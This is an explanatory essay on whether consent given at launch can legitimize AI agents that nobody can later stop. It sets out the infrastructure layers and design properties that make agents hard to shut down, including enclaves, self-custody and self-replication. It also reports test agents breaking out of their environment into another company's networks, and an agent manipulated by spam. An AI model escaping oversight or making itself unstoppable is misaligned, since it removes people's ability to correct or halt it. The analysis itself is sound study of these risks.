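# Irrevocable deployment of AI agents: can consent given once at launch legitimize an agent that no one can later stop?

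## What does it mean to launch an AI agent irrevocably?

An irrevocable deployment of an AI agent is a launch after which the launcher has no effective way to stop, change or recall the agent. The launcher is the person or group that puts the agent into operation and gives it its goal, money and permissions. Most launches are revocable. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can switch it off, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. But some people launch agents on blockchains, in sealed hardware or on computers that belong to many strangers, and keep no off switch. Whoever does this agrees once, at the start, to whatever the agent does afterwards. The question is whether this launch-time consent can make the agent's later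 acts legitimate (rightful, and not merely lawful) when nobody can easily stop them.

### The parts

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Definitions vary a good deal, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did not settle on one. Instead, it required each of the 30 widely used agents it catalogued to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad objective such as "make money" over several steps, change things in the world through software tools, and cope with vague instructions. The index uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not a will of the agent's own, and the question about consent arises even in this weaker sense.

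A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, copied across many computers, in which each new block of entries contains a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it. If anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprints in later blocks no longer match, so the other computers can detect the change and reject it. An attacker with more than half of the resources that go into producing blocks can still replace recent ones, though this takes more resources the further back the change reaches. For this reason, Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) write in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, that the common description of blockchains as immutable is "not strictly true". They add that a blockchain most users have abandoned may never quite shut down, because a few computers may keep running it.

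A private key is a secret number that lets its holder sign transactions that spend the money at a matching address. Control depends on having the key, not on who the holder is, so a program can hold money this way without a bank account. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a lost key, so the money at its address is lost too.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and that its author cannot change unless the code allows it. Despite the name, it is not intelligent and need not be a legal contract. It can hold money and pay it out when someone sends it the right input.

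An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes how an agent can keep its private key and its model inside an enclave, which can issue cryptographic proof that the code running there is the code people expect. The owner can still unplug the machine.

A decentralized compute network is a market in which many independent owners rent out computers under rules enforced by software. Smart contracts assign the work and pay for it. If one owner withdraws a machine, an agent may be able to resume on another, so unplugging one machine may not stop it.

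An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run a copy without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues treat the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on access that the model's owner can cut off, as an agent using a closed model does.

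The last item, a self-renewing account, is an ordinary cloud account that the agent keeps open by paying its own bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places agents of this kind on the second of four levels of independence, above tools that run on a human sponsor's money and below agents that can copy themselves to new hosts. The hosting company can still shut the agent down, no matter how much money the agent has.

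So a launcher who throws away the password to such an account has made an irrevocable deployment, because the launcher can no longer end it. The agent is not unstoppable, though, since that would mean no single identifiable party could end it. Being unstoppable is also a matter of degree, because many parties acting together, or one party with enough money, may still be able to end an agent that no single party could end cheaply.

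### Acting alone and being hard to end

Autonomy, in the sense of acting without continuous direction, is separate from resistance to being ended. In Hu and Rong's first example, an agent on a commercial cloud service might plan and act for weeks without human input, yet the provider can terminate it immediately. In their second, a program might follow a few rigid rules but run on infrastructure that nobody can override. They call resistance to being ended "sovereignty" and define it as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". The term doesn't imply a right to rule. They tie it to what they call infrastructural hardness, which is how strongly the underlying systems resist an override by any one party.

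An example of the rigid kind runs on Ethereum, a blockchain for smart contracts. The project's page *Introduction to smart contracts* prints the code of a toy vending machine. It starts with 100 cupcakes, sells them to anyone who pays at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) apiece, and lets only its owner refill the stock. The code involves no judgment, and it has no function for pausing sales, changing the price or deleting the machine. It also has no function for withdrawing the earnings, so the customers' ether would stay in the contract. The owner can end sales only by not refilling the machine and letting the remaining stock sell out.

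Autonomy makes it hard to know at launch what one is consenting to, and resistance to being ended makes it hard to do anything about it later. The owner of the cupcake machine gives up control over something short enough to fit on a page, and can read it before launch. That gives the owner some protection, but not complete protection. Yaga and colleagues recount how in 2016 an attacker used flaws in an Ethereum smart contract known as the DAO to extract about $50 million. The cloud agent's user may be unable to predict what it will do, but can rely on someone being able to stop it. A user who launches an agent that is both autonomous and hard to end has neither protection.

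### The grant-making agent

In a hypothetical case, a launcher wants to fund small neighborhood projects without a committee. She sets up an agent that reads applications, chooses among them and pays the winners. It runs an open-weight model on a decentralized compute network, and its private key is stored in an enclave and has never been visible to her. She gives the agent $120,000, in a form that keeps its dollar value. The agent costs $1,000 a month to run. She keeps no password, veto or other way to stop it.

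With no income, and before it makes any grants, the agent can run for 120 months, or ten years. Every grant shortens that and every donation lengthens it. If the agent gives away *g* dollars a month on average and takes in *r*, the money lasts

120,000 / (1,000 + *g* − *r*) months,

provided that the bottom of the fraction is above zero. Grants of $1,000 a month with no donations cut the ten years to five. If donations cover both the grants and the running costs, there is no date at which the money runs out.

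The monthly cost is plausible, though perhaps a little too neat. Qu and colleagues cite a vendor's claim that its model costs about one dollar an hour to run under certain configurations, or roughly $730 for a month of continuous use. They also warn that some agent software is far more expensive. Their definition of a self-sovereign agent requires more than this case does. Such an agent must be able to acquire enough resources to keep going without a fixed human sponsor, and they count it as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs. The grant-making agent could fall short of that revenue every month and still run for years after its launcher changed her mind, because she paid in advance.

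Suppose she changes her mind in month 30, perhaps because the agent has begun to favor applicants who have learned which phrases it rewards, or because she has lost her job and wants the rest of the money back. She announces that she no longer agrees to any of it, but the agent still makes its next payment on schedule.

### What did she do on the first day?

Whether her announcement changes anything depends partly on what kind of act the launch was. It could have been any of at least four, and people who say that she "consented" may mean any of them.

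The launcher may have been permitting something, which is what consent usually means in moral philosophy. Dougherty (2021) writes in *Consent* that permissive consent "releases people from duties". A homeowner who lets a neighbor cut through the garden, for example, lifts the neighbor's duty to keep out. This sense fits the agent awkwardly, because on the ordinary view software has no duties to be released from. But the people around it do, and the launcher's permission might let machine owners process her files and let grant recipients take what was her money. If the launch is permission in this sense, it covers only things that were hers to permit.

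Or she may have been authorizing the agent to act for her, as a client authorizes a lawyer to sign a settlement that binds the client. In that case, a funding agreement that the agent concludes in month 40 is her agreement, and she is bound by its terms. This commits her to much more than giving permission would, and calling the software an "agent" doesn't establish that she authorized it to represent her. Engineers use the word for software that acts, whether or not it represents anybody.

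A promise works in the other direction, by placing a duty on the person who makes it. The launcher might have told donors that the fund would run untouched until its money was gone. A donor who then put in $5,000 would have a legitimate complaint if she interfered, and could also release her from the promise. But a promise normally leaves its maker able to break it. An irrevocable launch removes the launcher's ability to interfere and does not, by itself, create a duty to anyone. If she tells nobody about the agent, she has made no promise, even though she can no longer stop it.

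Finally, she may have given something away. A completed gift is the most natural model for the finality of an irrevocable launch, since someone who gives away a bicycle has no continuing permission to cancel when she sees how the new owner rides it. But a gift needs a recipient, and Hu and Rong note that the law does not recognize AI agents as persons who can bear rights and obligations. If the agent cannot own the $120,000, it is hard to say who received it on the first day. It is easier to say that each grant becomes a gift when the agent pays it out. Payments already made would then be final, but the status of the money still in the wallet would remain open.

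A single launch can combine these acts, and the grant-making case probably does. A defender of the launch can then justify one act with a reason that fits another. For example, "she gave it away" is a good answer to a demand for the return of last year's grants, but it doesn't adequately answer the complaint that the agent is still signing agreements in her name. Those signatures depend on her authorization, which may end on different terms.

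### Two ways of taking it back

Withdrawal also has two senses. Withdrawing consent in right ends the permission, even if the permitted activity continues. Withdrawing it in fact also ends the activity. Usually the second soon follows the first, as when a host asks a guest to leave and the guest leaves. If the guest stays, the host has withdrawn consent in right but not in fact, and the guest's presence, which was permissible before, is now a wrong.

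A launcher may also be able to stop an agent without having the right to. Suppose she had promised her donors not to interfere but had secretly kept a switch that would end the agent's activity. She might have had no right to use it. Hu and Rong draw on a similar distinction from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who separates authority, a recognized right to act, from control, which someone can exercise through force or technical means without that right.

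A person who launches an AI agent irrevocably loses the ability to stop it, but she does not obviously lose the right to withdraw her consent. We can't tell from the agent's behavior whether her permission has lapsed, because the software runs the same way in either case. Someone who thinks the permission survives needs a further argument, perhaps that she gave up the right to withdraw along with the means. Someone who thinks it has lapsed faces a different problem, because the agent goes on spending money and signing contracts without the consent that was supposed to justify it, and it can't be blamed for continuing the way a guest can be blamed for staying after being asked to leave.

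The question about legitimacy therefore has three parts. Does the consent bind the launcher, so that she has no valid complaint in month 30 about an arrangement she knowingly chose? Does it cover other people, such as the applicant whom the agent turns down for a bad reason, or the resident who lives next to a project it funded? And does it leave humans in control of the agent, when the last human decision about whether to run it may be ten years old? A yes to the first question would not imply a yes to the other two, since the resident, for example, never agreed to the launch.

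## Who can still stop an agent on decentralized infrastructure?

The launcher of the grant-making agent cannot stop it in month 30, but other people might be able to. The agent depends on others for electricity, an internet connection, computers, a working blockchain and money it can spend. It can be stopped if any one of these suppliers could end it alone, but that supplier would also need a reason to act.

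### The six layers

Hu and Rong divide the infrastructure of a decentralized agent into six layers. From bottom to top, these are the physical network of cables, data centers and wireless links; the internet protocols that route data; the blockchain; the compute network that matches jobs with machines; the enclave; and the agent itself, meaning its model, memory and private keys. Hu and Rong do not estimate how much an intervention at each layer would cost or how long it would take, so the third column below gives only rough judgments for the grant-making agent.

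| Layer | Who could intervene | Cost and delay | What would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical network | Telecom companies and data center owners, or a government that orders them to act | Low for one known building, within hours or days. A wide outage would cut off everyone else too | The money, and the agent if it can restart elsewhere |
| Internet protocols | Internet providers, usually under a court or government order | Low for a known address, but an order may take weeks and traffic can take other routes | The money and the running agent, with fewer connections |
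| Blockchain | A supermajority of validators (the computers that approve new blocks), together with developers and exchanges | Very high, and weeks at best | Whatever the change does not touch, and perhaps the old chain |
| Compute network | One owner, for one machine. Many owners acting together, for the whole network | Almost free and immediate for one machine, high and slow for all of them | The money, and probably the agent on another machine |
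| Enclave | The machine's owner, who can cut the power but cannot look inside. The chip's maker has no remote access | Immediate for a shutdown. Changing the agent's behavior would take a flaw in the hardware | Everything outside that machine |
| Agent | Anyone to whom its code gives a permission, or the owner of a closed model that it uses | Seconds, if such a person exists | The money, though perhaps nobody could move it |

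Most of the easy interventions affect the agent only locally. Many people usually have to act together to affect it everywhere. Hu and Rong argue that responsibility for the agent's acts is similarly spread across the layers of the infrastructure.

Their list leaves out two parties who could each do a lot alone to stop the agent. One is the issuer of its money. The launcher funded her agent in a form that keeps its dollar value, which usually means a stablecoin, a blockchain token that a company backs with dollars. Circle and Tether issue two of the most widely used stablecoins. Both companies can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group. If the launcher's $120,000 is in one of these tokens,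 the issuer could freeze it and leave the agent with nothing to spend. The agent would then run until its prepaid computing ran out, perhaps within a month.

The other missing party is any online service the agent uses to reach people. If the agent takes applications through a social media account and the platform closes that account, the agent keeps its money and continues running but no longer receives applications.

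### What makes an agent hard to stop

Hu and Rong name six properties that raise infrastructural hardness:

- Decentralized execution: many computers in different places run the agent's computation.
- Self-custody: the agent alone controls its keys, credentials and assets.
- Governance by protocol: nobody can change the network's settings without the agreement of many participants.
- Economic resilience: the agent has enough resources to continue without any particular provider.
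- Immutable code: nobody can modify the program after launch.
- Path dependency: past choices restrict later changes. If hundreds of other programs rely on a contract's present behavior, for instance, changing it would break them.

The grant-making agent does well on self-custody and fairly well on decentralized execution. Its economic resilience also looks good because the launcher paid in advance, but that resilience depends on one company honoring its own tokens.

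It is tempting to add these properties up and call the total the agent's hardness. Hu and Rong write that an agent inherits protection from each layer while remaining vulnerable to failures at any layer, and the vulnerability matters more to someone who wants to stop it. If the agent needs every layer, the cost of ending it is the cost of the cheapest cut:

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Here cᵢ is the cost of cutting the agent off from everything that could serve it at layer *i*. If a layer has many interchangeable suppliers, cᵢ is the sum of the costs of cutting it off from each one.

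Suppose that 40 machine owners could host the agent and that making each one refuse takes $2,000 of legal work (these figures are invented). Stopping the agent at that layer would cost $80,000. But if an order against the company that issues its dollar token costs $15,000, then stopping the whole agent costs $15,000, whether there are 40 machine owners or 4,000. An agent can therefore be fairly easy to stop even if several of its layers are very hard to shut down.

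The formula also assumes that someone is trying to stop the agent. A token issuer that answers to sanctions authorities has no obvious reason to freeze a neighborhood grant fund just because its founder has second thoughts.

### The DAO fork

Ethereum's users intervened at the blockchain layer in 2016, although it seems the hardest layer at which to do so. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, and it held roughly 14 percent of all the ether then in existence. On June 17, an attacker began draining about $50 million from it. Under the fund's own code, the ether went into a kind of subsidiary fund and the attacker couldn't withdraw it for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

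Ethereum's developers first proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that would make miners (who produced Ethereum's blocks at the time) refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. They dropped it after researchers pointed out that attackers could exploit the new rule to clog the network. The next proposal was a hard fork, a rule change that makes computers running the old software reject the new blocks. On July 20 the new software moved the ether into a contract from which the fund's investors could reclaim it. The blockchain still recorded the attack, but the fork overrode the resulting balances.

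Nobody had the authority to order this. The developers wrote the change, but it took effect only because most miners chose to run it and because exchanges and users treated the resulting chain as Ethereum. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, a large majority favored the fork, though the holders of most ether didn't vote. A minority objected that a contract is worth little if a majority can override it. They continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

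The reversal took 33 days and a great deal of voluntary cooperation, and it succeeded on only one of the two resulting chains. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because the loss was enormous and the money stayed in a known place while people decided what to do. A launcher who regrets a $120,000 grant fund can't expect Ethereum's users to split their currency for her. A fork also can change only what is on the chain, so it could take away the agent's money but not switch off a model running on somebody's computer.

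Stopping an agent on other chains may take less agreement. Allen and colleagues repeat the complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Where a few companies run most of a chain's computers, those companies may be enough to intervene. Allen and colleagues also note that some blockchains have had repeated outages, while Bitcoin has had no major one for well over a decade. The fact that an agent runs on a blockchain is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to stop, unless one knows which blockchain.

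### A cloud account that pays its own bills

A hosting company can shut down an agent with a self-renewing account in minutes, but its staff may not know the agent exists. They can see from the company's records that a customer rents a server and pays on time, but they may not be able to tell that the customer is now a program, or that the person who opened the account has thrown away the password and wants the account closed.

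She could write to the company, but it would have good reason to hesitate, because an impostor would send much the same letter. In October 2024 hackers took over the X account of Andy Ayrey, creator of the AI agent Truth Terminal. Ayrey told Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, that the attacker had used fake documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his web domain, and that regaining the account took three days. With proof of identity and some early invoices, the launcher might persuade her hosting company within days or weeks. Someone who merely objects to a project the agent funded has less evidence to offer and might need a court order.

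To find such agents without waiting for a letter, the company could monitor for unusual patterns in how software rents computing resources, as Qu and colleagues suggest. This might catch an agent that suddenly rents fifty servers, but it would probably miss a grant-making agent that rents the same server every month for ten years.

Compute networks with enclaves hide jobs from machine owners by design, and Hu and Rong point out that an owner who hosts a sealed job cannot know what it computes. The owner can stop an agent on that machine but cannot tell whether it is running there. To be sure of not hosting a particular agent, the owner would have to refuse every sealed job and lose the rent from all of them.

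### Spore.fun, Truth Terminal and Freysa

Hu and Rong use three real projects to illustrate different degrees of hardness. All three depend on more people than their publicity suggests.

Spore.fun is the hardest of them to stop. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a compute network with enclaves, launched it in December 2024 as an experiment in AI agent evolution. Each agent issues a memecoin (a joke currency that people trade for profit) on the Solana blockchain and uses the proceeds to rent computing from Phala. Under the project's rules, an agent whose coin reaches a total value of $500,000 may produce offspring. An agent that misses this target within a set period, such as 14 days, must destroy itself.

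Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of whether the project's developers can stop its agents. In *Spore in the Wild* (2025), they report that the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. In their 2026 paper, they call the project a nearly maximal case of sovereignty and claim that even the original developers cannot terminate an agent after launch. The 2025 account seems more reliable on this point because it draws on four months of observation and on interviews with the core developers, while the 2026 paper describes the project only briefly. The developers may have removed the switch in the meantime, but the 2026 paper doesn't say so.

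The 2025 study also shows how much the agents depended on outsiders. The agents found their buyers on X, which capped each account at 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer interface, and reserved the right to suspend accounts it judged inauthentic. When automated traders known as snipers began buying up new coins as soon as they appeared, the developers had to write defenses for later generations. Most of all, the agents needed people to keep buying. The first agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, but in Hu and Rong's figures from May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the first agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The others died from a lack of demand, even though sealed hardware had protected them from interference.

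Truth Terminal is much easier to stop. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes it as a modified version of the open-weight model Llama 70b, with limited autonomy to post on X. It became famous after the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin and a stranger launched a memecoin based on one of its running jokes. Hu and Rong call its sovereignty only partial, because X could suspend its account.

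Walker reports that Truth Terminal cannot post without Ayrey's input, which is reason to doubt that it is sovereign. Ayrey looks through its candidate posts, tries to pick the one that best represents what the AI was getting at, and asks for more if one would do serious harm. He says letting the agent act completely alone would be easy but "irresponsible". Truth Terminal therefore isn't an irrevocable deployment, since Ayrey could stop it from posting by approving nothing. He has also set up an organization, which is to be a non-profit, to own the agent's wallets.

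Freysa was an experiment in which people tried to persuade an AI agent to release a prize fund. Hu and Rong count it as sovereign over the fund, since no human could override its decisions there except by persuading it. But they don't say where the model ran or whether the organizers could have shut the experiment down. An agent can control payments and still depend entirely on whoever runs its server.

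Other designers make an agent irrevocable only for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes tee_hee_he, an agent whose credentials stayed inside an enclave until a timed recovery window.

### How near are agents to sustaining themselves?

All of these agents were funded by gifts or speculation. Qu and colleagues require more of what they call a self-sovereign agent. It must work without real-time human oversight, acquire and spend its own resources, be able to move to or restart on other infrastructure, and adapt to changing conditions. Their four levels add these abilities roughly one at a time, and the means of stopping the agent changes with each level.

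At level 1 a human sponsor supplies everything, and anyone who can end the process or revoke the agent's credentials can stop it. Level 2 begins when the agent's expected revenue over some period covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying blockchain fees and repeating failed attempts. A sponsor can no longer end the agent by refusing to pay, but the hosting company can still shut it down. At level 3 the agent can start copies of itself on other hosts, and what matters is whether new copies appear faster than other people take them down:

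λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If an agent has 40 copies, starts 8 new ones a week and loses 10, the last copy disappears after 20 weeks. If it instead starts 10 a week and loses 8, the number grows. At level 4, the agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code in response to people's efforts to limit it.

The grant-making agent doesn't fit any level of this ladder. It can run without the income that level 2 requires because its launcher paid in advance. But the compute network may also restart it on a new machine, which gives it a limited form of the persistence found at level 3.

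As for agents that support themselves, Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built around real freelance projects, on which one leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of the work to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a lot since then. Their finding that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's earnings and running costs together is probably less dated. Without such a benchmark, nobody can say with much confidence how close any agent is to breaking even. They also note that most existing blockchain agents are fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually memecoins.

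The IC3 survey, announced in June (University of Bern, 2026) and revised in August, has a short section on "unstoppable autonomous agents". Allen and colleagues treat them mainly as a future danger. They cite experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine, and others in which models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside infrastructure but not the whole process, partly because they struggled with identity checks. They conclude that replication onto outside infrastructure is still out of reach. They also reject the popular claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent pay for things without asking anyone, but whoever runs its server can still turn it off.

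Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, thinks today's most advanced systems may already have every ability on Qu and colleagues' list. His main example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, got onto the internet and entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human knew of it or had approved it. But the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, and Ball points out that somebody could have gone to the machines and cut the power as a last resort. He therefore calls the agents rogue but not sovereign.

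The incident doesn't settle the disagreement. By Ball's account, the agents didn't try to copy their weights or find other computers, so it is weak evidence about whether they could have. It does show that an agent can do serious damage even when someone has complete power to stop it, if that person doesn't know what is happening. The grant-making agent poses the opposite problem. It may do exactly what its launcher told it to, where everyone can see, but she cannot stop it.

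An irrevocable launch requires less of the agent than these forecasts assume. Tests of self-replication measure whether a model can escape the control of the people who run it. A launcher who gives up control on purpose has already completed that step, which was difficult for the models in the IC3 survey's examples.

### How many are strictly unstoppable?

On the evidence above, none of the four real cases clearly meets the strict standard, that no single identifiable party can end the agent.

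| Agent | What it still depends on | Who could end it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun's agents | Phala's machines, Solana, X, and buyers for their coins | The developers, unless they have given up their kill switch |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey's approval, X | Ayrey |
| Freysa | The blockchain that held the prize, and a server somewhere | Unclear for the whole experiment. Nobody, for its payment decisions |
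| OpenAI's test agents | OpenAI's computers | OpenAI |
| Grant-making agent (hypothetical) | Rented machines, a blockchain, a dollar token | The token's issuer, by freezing its money |

Spore.fun's agents come closest to being unstoppable, and would be if the kill switch is gone and Phala's network is as decentralized as its design suggests. Freysa was final in one narrow respect. The other two agents could be stopped at any time. These four cases are a small and probably skewed sample, since researchers and journalists write about agents that seek attention, and the table would miss an agent that someone launched quietly and never mentioned.

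The programs that most clearly meet the standard are simple smart contracts, not AI agents. No one person can delete the cupcake vending machine from Ethereum, though enough of Ethereum's users could override it together, as they did with the DAO. An AI model needs far more computing, so for now it has to run on hardware that somebody owns and that must be paid for regularly.

In realistic cases, the launcher usually cannot stop the agent but someone else can, such as a token issuer, a hosting company or a social network. None of them agreed to supervise the agent, and each has its own reasons for acting. A token issuer may freeze the agent's money within days if a sanctions office lists the agent's address, but it may not reply to a launcher who writes to say that she has changed her mind.

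## Why would anyone launch an agent they cannot stop?

The best reason to launch an agent without an off switch is that some people may refuse to deal with the agent while its launcher has one, because they can't know what she will do with it. If she considers only her own plans for the agent, giving up the switch looks like a pure loss. Even if she wants the agent to run for ten years, she could keep the switch and never use it. The agent would make the same grants, and she could still step in if something went wrong.

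### The value of having no choice

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim promises not to go to the police, but both men know he will have no reason to keep his word once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to some crime of his own, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. The victim gets released because he has given up the option of safely going to the police.

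The same reasoning explains why a company benefits from the "right" to be sued. Few people would lend to a company they could never take to court. In both cases, the commitment helps only if the other side knows about it and believes it will hold, so a launcher gains nothing by secretly destroying her password.

Suppose the grant-making agent offers $4,000 to anyone who repairs a playground, and pays when the work is finished. The repair costs an applicant $1,500, and the launcher values the repaired playground at $6,000 (these figures are invented).

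| What happens | Applicant's gain | Launcher's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant never starts | $0 | $0 |
| He repairs the playground and the agent pays him | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| He repairs it and the launcher takes the money back first | −$1,500 | $6,000 |

If the launcher can take the money back and cares only about her own gain, she will do so as soon as the playground is finished. The applicant can foresee this, so he never starts and both get nothing. If she cannot take the money back, he does the work and she ends up $2,000 better off than if she could.

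Few people who set up a neighborhood fund are that ruthless. If the applicant thinks there is a probability *q* that she will take the money back, his expected gain is

4,000 × (1 − *q*) − 1,500,

which is positive as long as *q* is below 62.5 percent. He would probably take that risk with a launcher who seemed at all decent. But if the repair cost him $3,600, he would need *q* to be below 10 percent, and he might not be that sure of a stranger. Irrevocability is therefore worth most when applicants have thin margins or little reason to trust the launcher. It also protects them only from her, since the company that issues the agent's dollar tokens could still freeze them.

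### Do the people who build these agents give this reason?

People who launch such agents mostly explain the choice in terms of trust. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 13 people who had experience deploying decentralized agents, and on recordings of ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. Most of the interviewees were developers or founders at blockchain and decentralized computing companies. One researcher labeled the passages in three transcripts by topic, checked the labels with the others and applied them to the remaining transcripts. The team then grouped the labels into themes. This method is good for finding people's reasons, but it doesn't show how common each reason is.

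Hu and colleagues identify trust as the main motive. One developer told them that buyers trust an agent that holds its own private keys, because no human can suddenly sell off its coins and leave everyone else with worthless ones. Another asked how people who deposit money with an agent can know that nobody has a back door. He proposed running the agent in an enclave and proving each decision cryptographically. Participants also distrusted centralized systems, in which one company or administrator can change the rules.

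Some of their other reasons support automation and openness more than irrevocability. The creator of a blockchain social app liked that anyone can see an agent's votes and payments, and that it keeps carrying out a policy after people leave, without anyone having to sign transactions in the middle of the night. An agent with an off switch could do all of that. One developer said that AIs won't trick people the way humans do, which is hard to accept because Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models.

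The participants also had worries. The app's creator said that agents on it posted content that nobody could delete, even when it broke community norms. A developer said that attackers spammed a Spore.fun agent's social media feed with claims about a coin called Betty's token until the agent believed it owned the coin. Others pointed out that nobody can punish an agent and that proving one has shut down for good is very hard.

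Several of them wanted some way to restrain or stop agents, so even in this community, enthusiasm for agents that nobody can stop is far from complete. One favored human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, and another mentioned a group that could freeze an agent. The developer who described the spam attack said that his team had added a kill switch to Spore.fun, which stops an agent when the total value of its coin falls for two weeks. This rule is automatic, so it doesn't show whether the developers could also stop an agent whenever they liked. In one of the recorded talks, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

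The sample was probably friendlier to such agents than the public is. At least five of the 13 participants worked for companies that provide decentralized computing or infrastructure, and recruitment relied largely on personal referrals. No participant spoke as an applicant whom an agent had turned down.

A less admirable motive is also possible, which is to avoid liability. One developer said that his team remained legally responsible for an agent because the team controlled whether it kept running. Developers who believe this have a reason to give up control, whether or not doing so would protect them in court.

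Making money is a poor reason to give up all control. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle the earnings of an agent that copies itself. Each copy can keep everything it earns, all copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep what it needs and pay the developer a share of the surplus. They expect the two that pay the developer to appear first. The shared wallet also lets the developer restrain the agents by withdrawing the money. A developer who gives up both the income and the controls presumably has another motive, and Qu and colleagues mention open-ended experimentation as a possible one.

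### Proving that nobody is pulling the strings

Andrew Russell says he cannot turn off Costanza, an agent he made. Such a statement may be honest, but a stranger deciding whether to rely on the agent has to take the maker's word for it.

TEE_HEE was an attempt to replace the maker's word with proof. Team members from Nous Research, an AI company, and the blockchain groups Teleport and Flashbots built it to post on X, the social network, and to hold its own Ethereum wallet. They complained that observers of an agent such as Truth Terminal can't rule out that a person is making the decisions. A maker can promise to forget a password but can't prove having forgotten it. (TEE_HEE is the agent mentioned earlier under its account name, tee_hee_he.)

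Its makers gave a program inside an enclave the login details of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one that no human had seen. It then took over the X account in the same way, moved it to the new email address, and removed any linked phone number, connected apps and open sessions. The enclave then produced a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the running software and the name of the X account. It could include that name only after taking over the account, so anyone could compare the fingerprint with the published code and check that the makers could no longer log in.

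The lockout was temporary. Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, an explainer from the company behind the enclave network, dates the launch to October 29, 2024. The program was to print the login details in a log seven days later, so people were due to regain control of the account on November 5. Even during that week, the makers could unplug the one machine the agent ran on.

The proof also didn't cover TEE_HEE's language model, which ran outside the enclave through a service called OpenRouter. The makers acknowledged that they were trusting that service to run the model faithfully. The certificate could show that nobody else had the password, but not that every post came from the model they had named.

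Still, the certificate had a practical use for buyers. An hour and a half after the launch, someone created a memecoin called $TEE, and Phala told curious readers that they could use the certificate to verify that the agent had no link to the coin. But the certificate doesn't show what the agent's makers might have done from another address.

TEE_HEE's makers had to give up the password to convince people that no human was writing the posts, but they could keep the ability to unplug the machine, because switching an agent off doesn't let anyone write its posts. Similarly, the playground applicant needs to know that the launcher can't take his $4,000, but he may not mind if she can stop the agent from offering new grants.

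### Protection from governments and heirs

A launcher may trust herself completely and still worry that other people, such as government officials, could force her to shut the agent down. If she launches it without an off switch, there is no point in threatening her, because she could not comply.

The venture capitalist Fred Wilson gave an example in *Software That You Can't Shut Down*, a June 2023 post on his blog, AVC. He imagined an AI that is better than humans at teaching children to read, and authorities who ban it because they think only people should teach reading. He argued that if the AI is written into a smart contract on a fully decentralized blockchain, it will keep running as long as someone maintains the chain. He added that those in power have at various times tried to suppress alcohol, sex between people who love each other, and books about racism.

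As these examples show, governments do sometimes ban harmless or valuable things. But a blockchain protects software from justified bans just as well as from foolish ones. If the reading teacher frightened children or collected their addresses, parents who wanted to stop it would face the same obstacle as the censors. Wilson's argument therefore depends on the claim that wrongful bans do more harm than justified ones prevent, which he doesn't argue for. The technology is also less protective than he assumed, because somebody can still unplug the hardware the model runs on.

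Death raises a similar problem, since a dead person can't defend her wishes. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) designed a system in which a person writes a will for an AI agent to carry out. An AI interviewer helps her draft it, and she can revise it and rehearse it in a simulation for as long as she lives. Once witnesses or official records establish her death, the will can no longer be changed, and the agent receives her money and follows her instructions indefinitely. The project is speculative. Participants only draft and simulate wills, and no agent acts for anyone who has died.

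Participants' early requests were often modest. One wanted the agent to keep retouching their social media photos forever, so as not to "look worse dead than I did alive". Another wanted it to greet the grandchildren each year at Qingming, a Chinese festival for honoring ancestors, and suggested they could send it cryptocurrency as an offering. For some Buddhist participants, an agent that never stops conflicted with the teaching of letting go. The interview is designed to work like a sales consultation, so these wills are better evidence of what people would ask such an agent to do than of whether they would want one.

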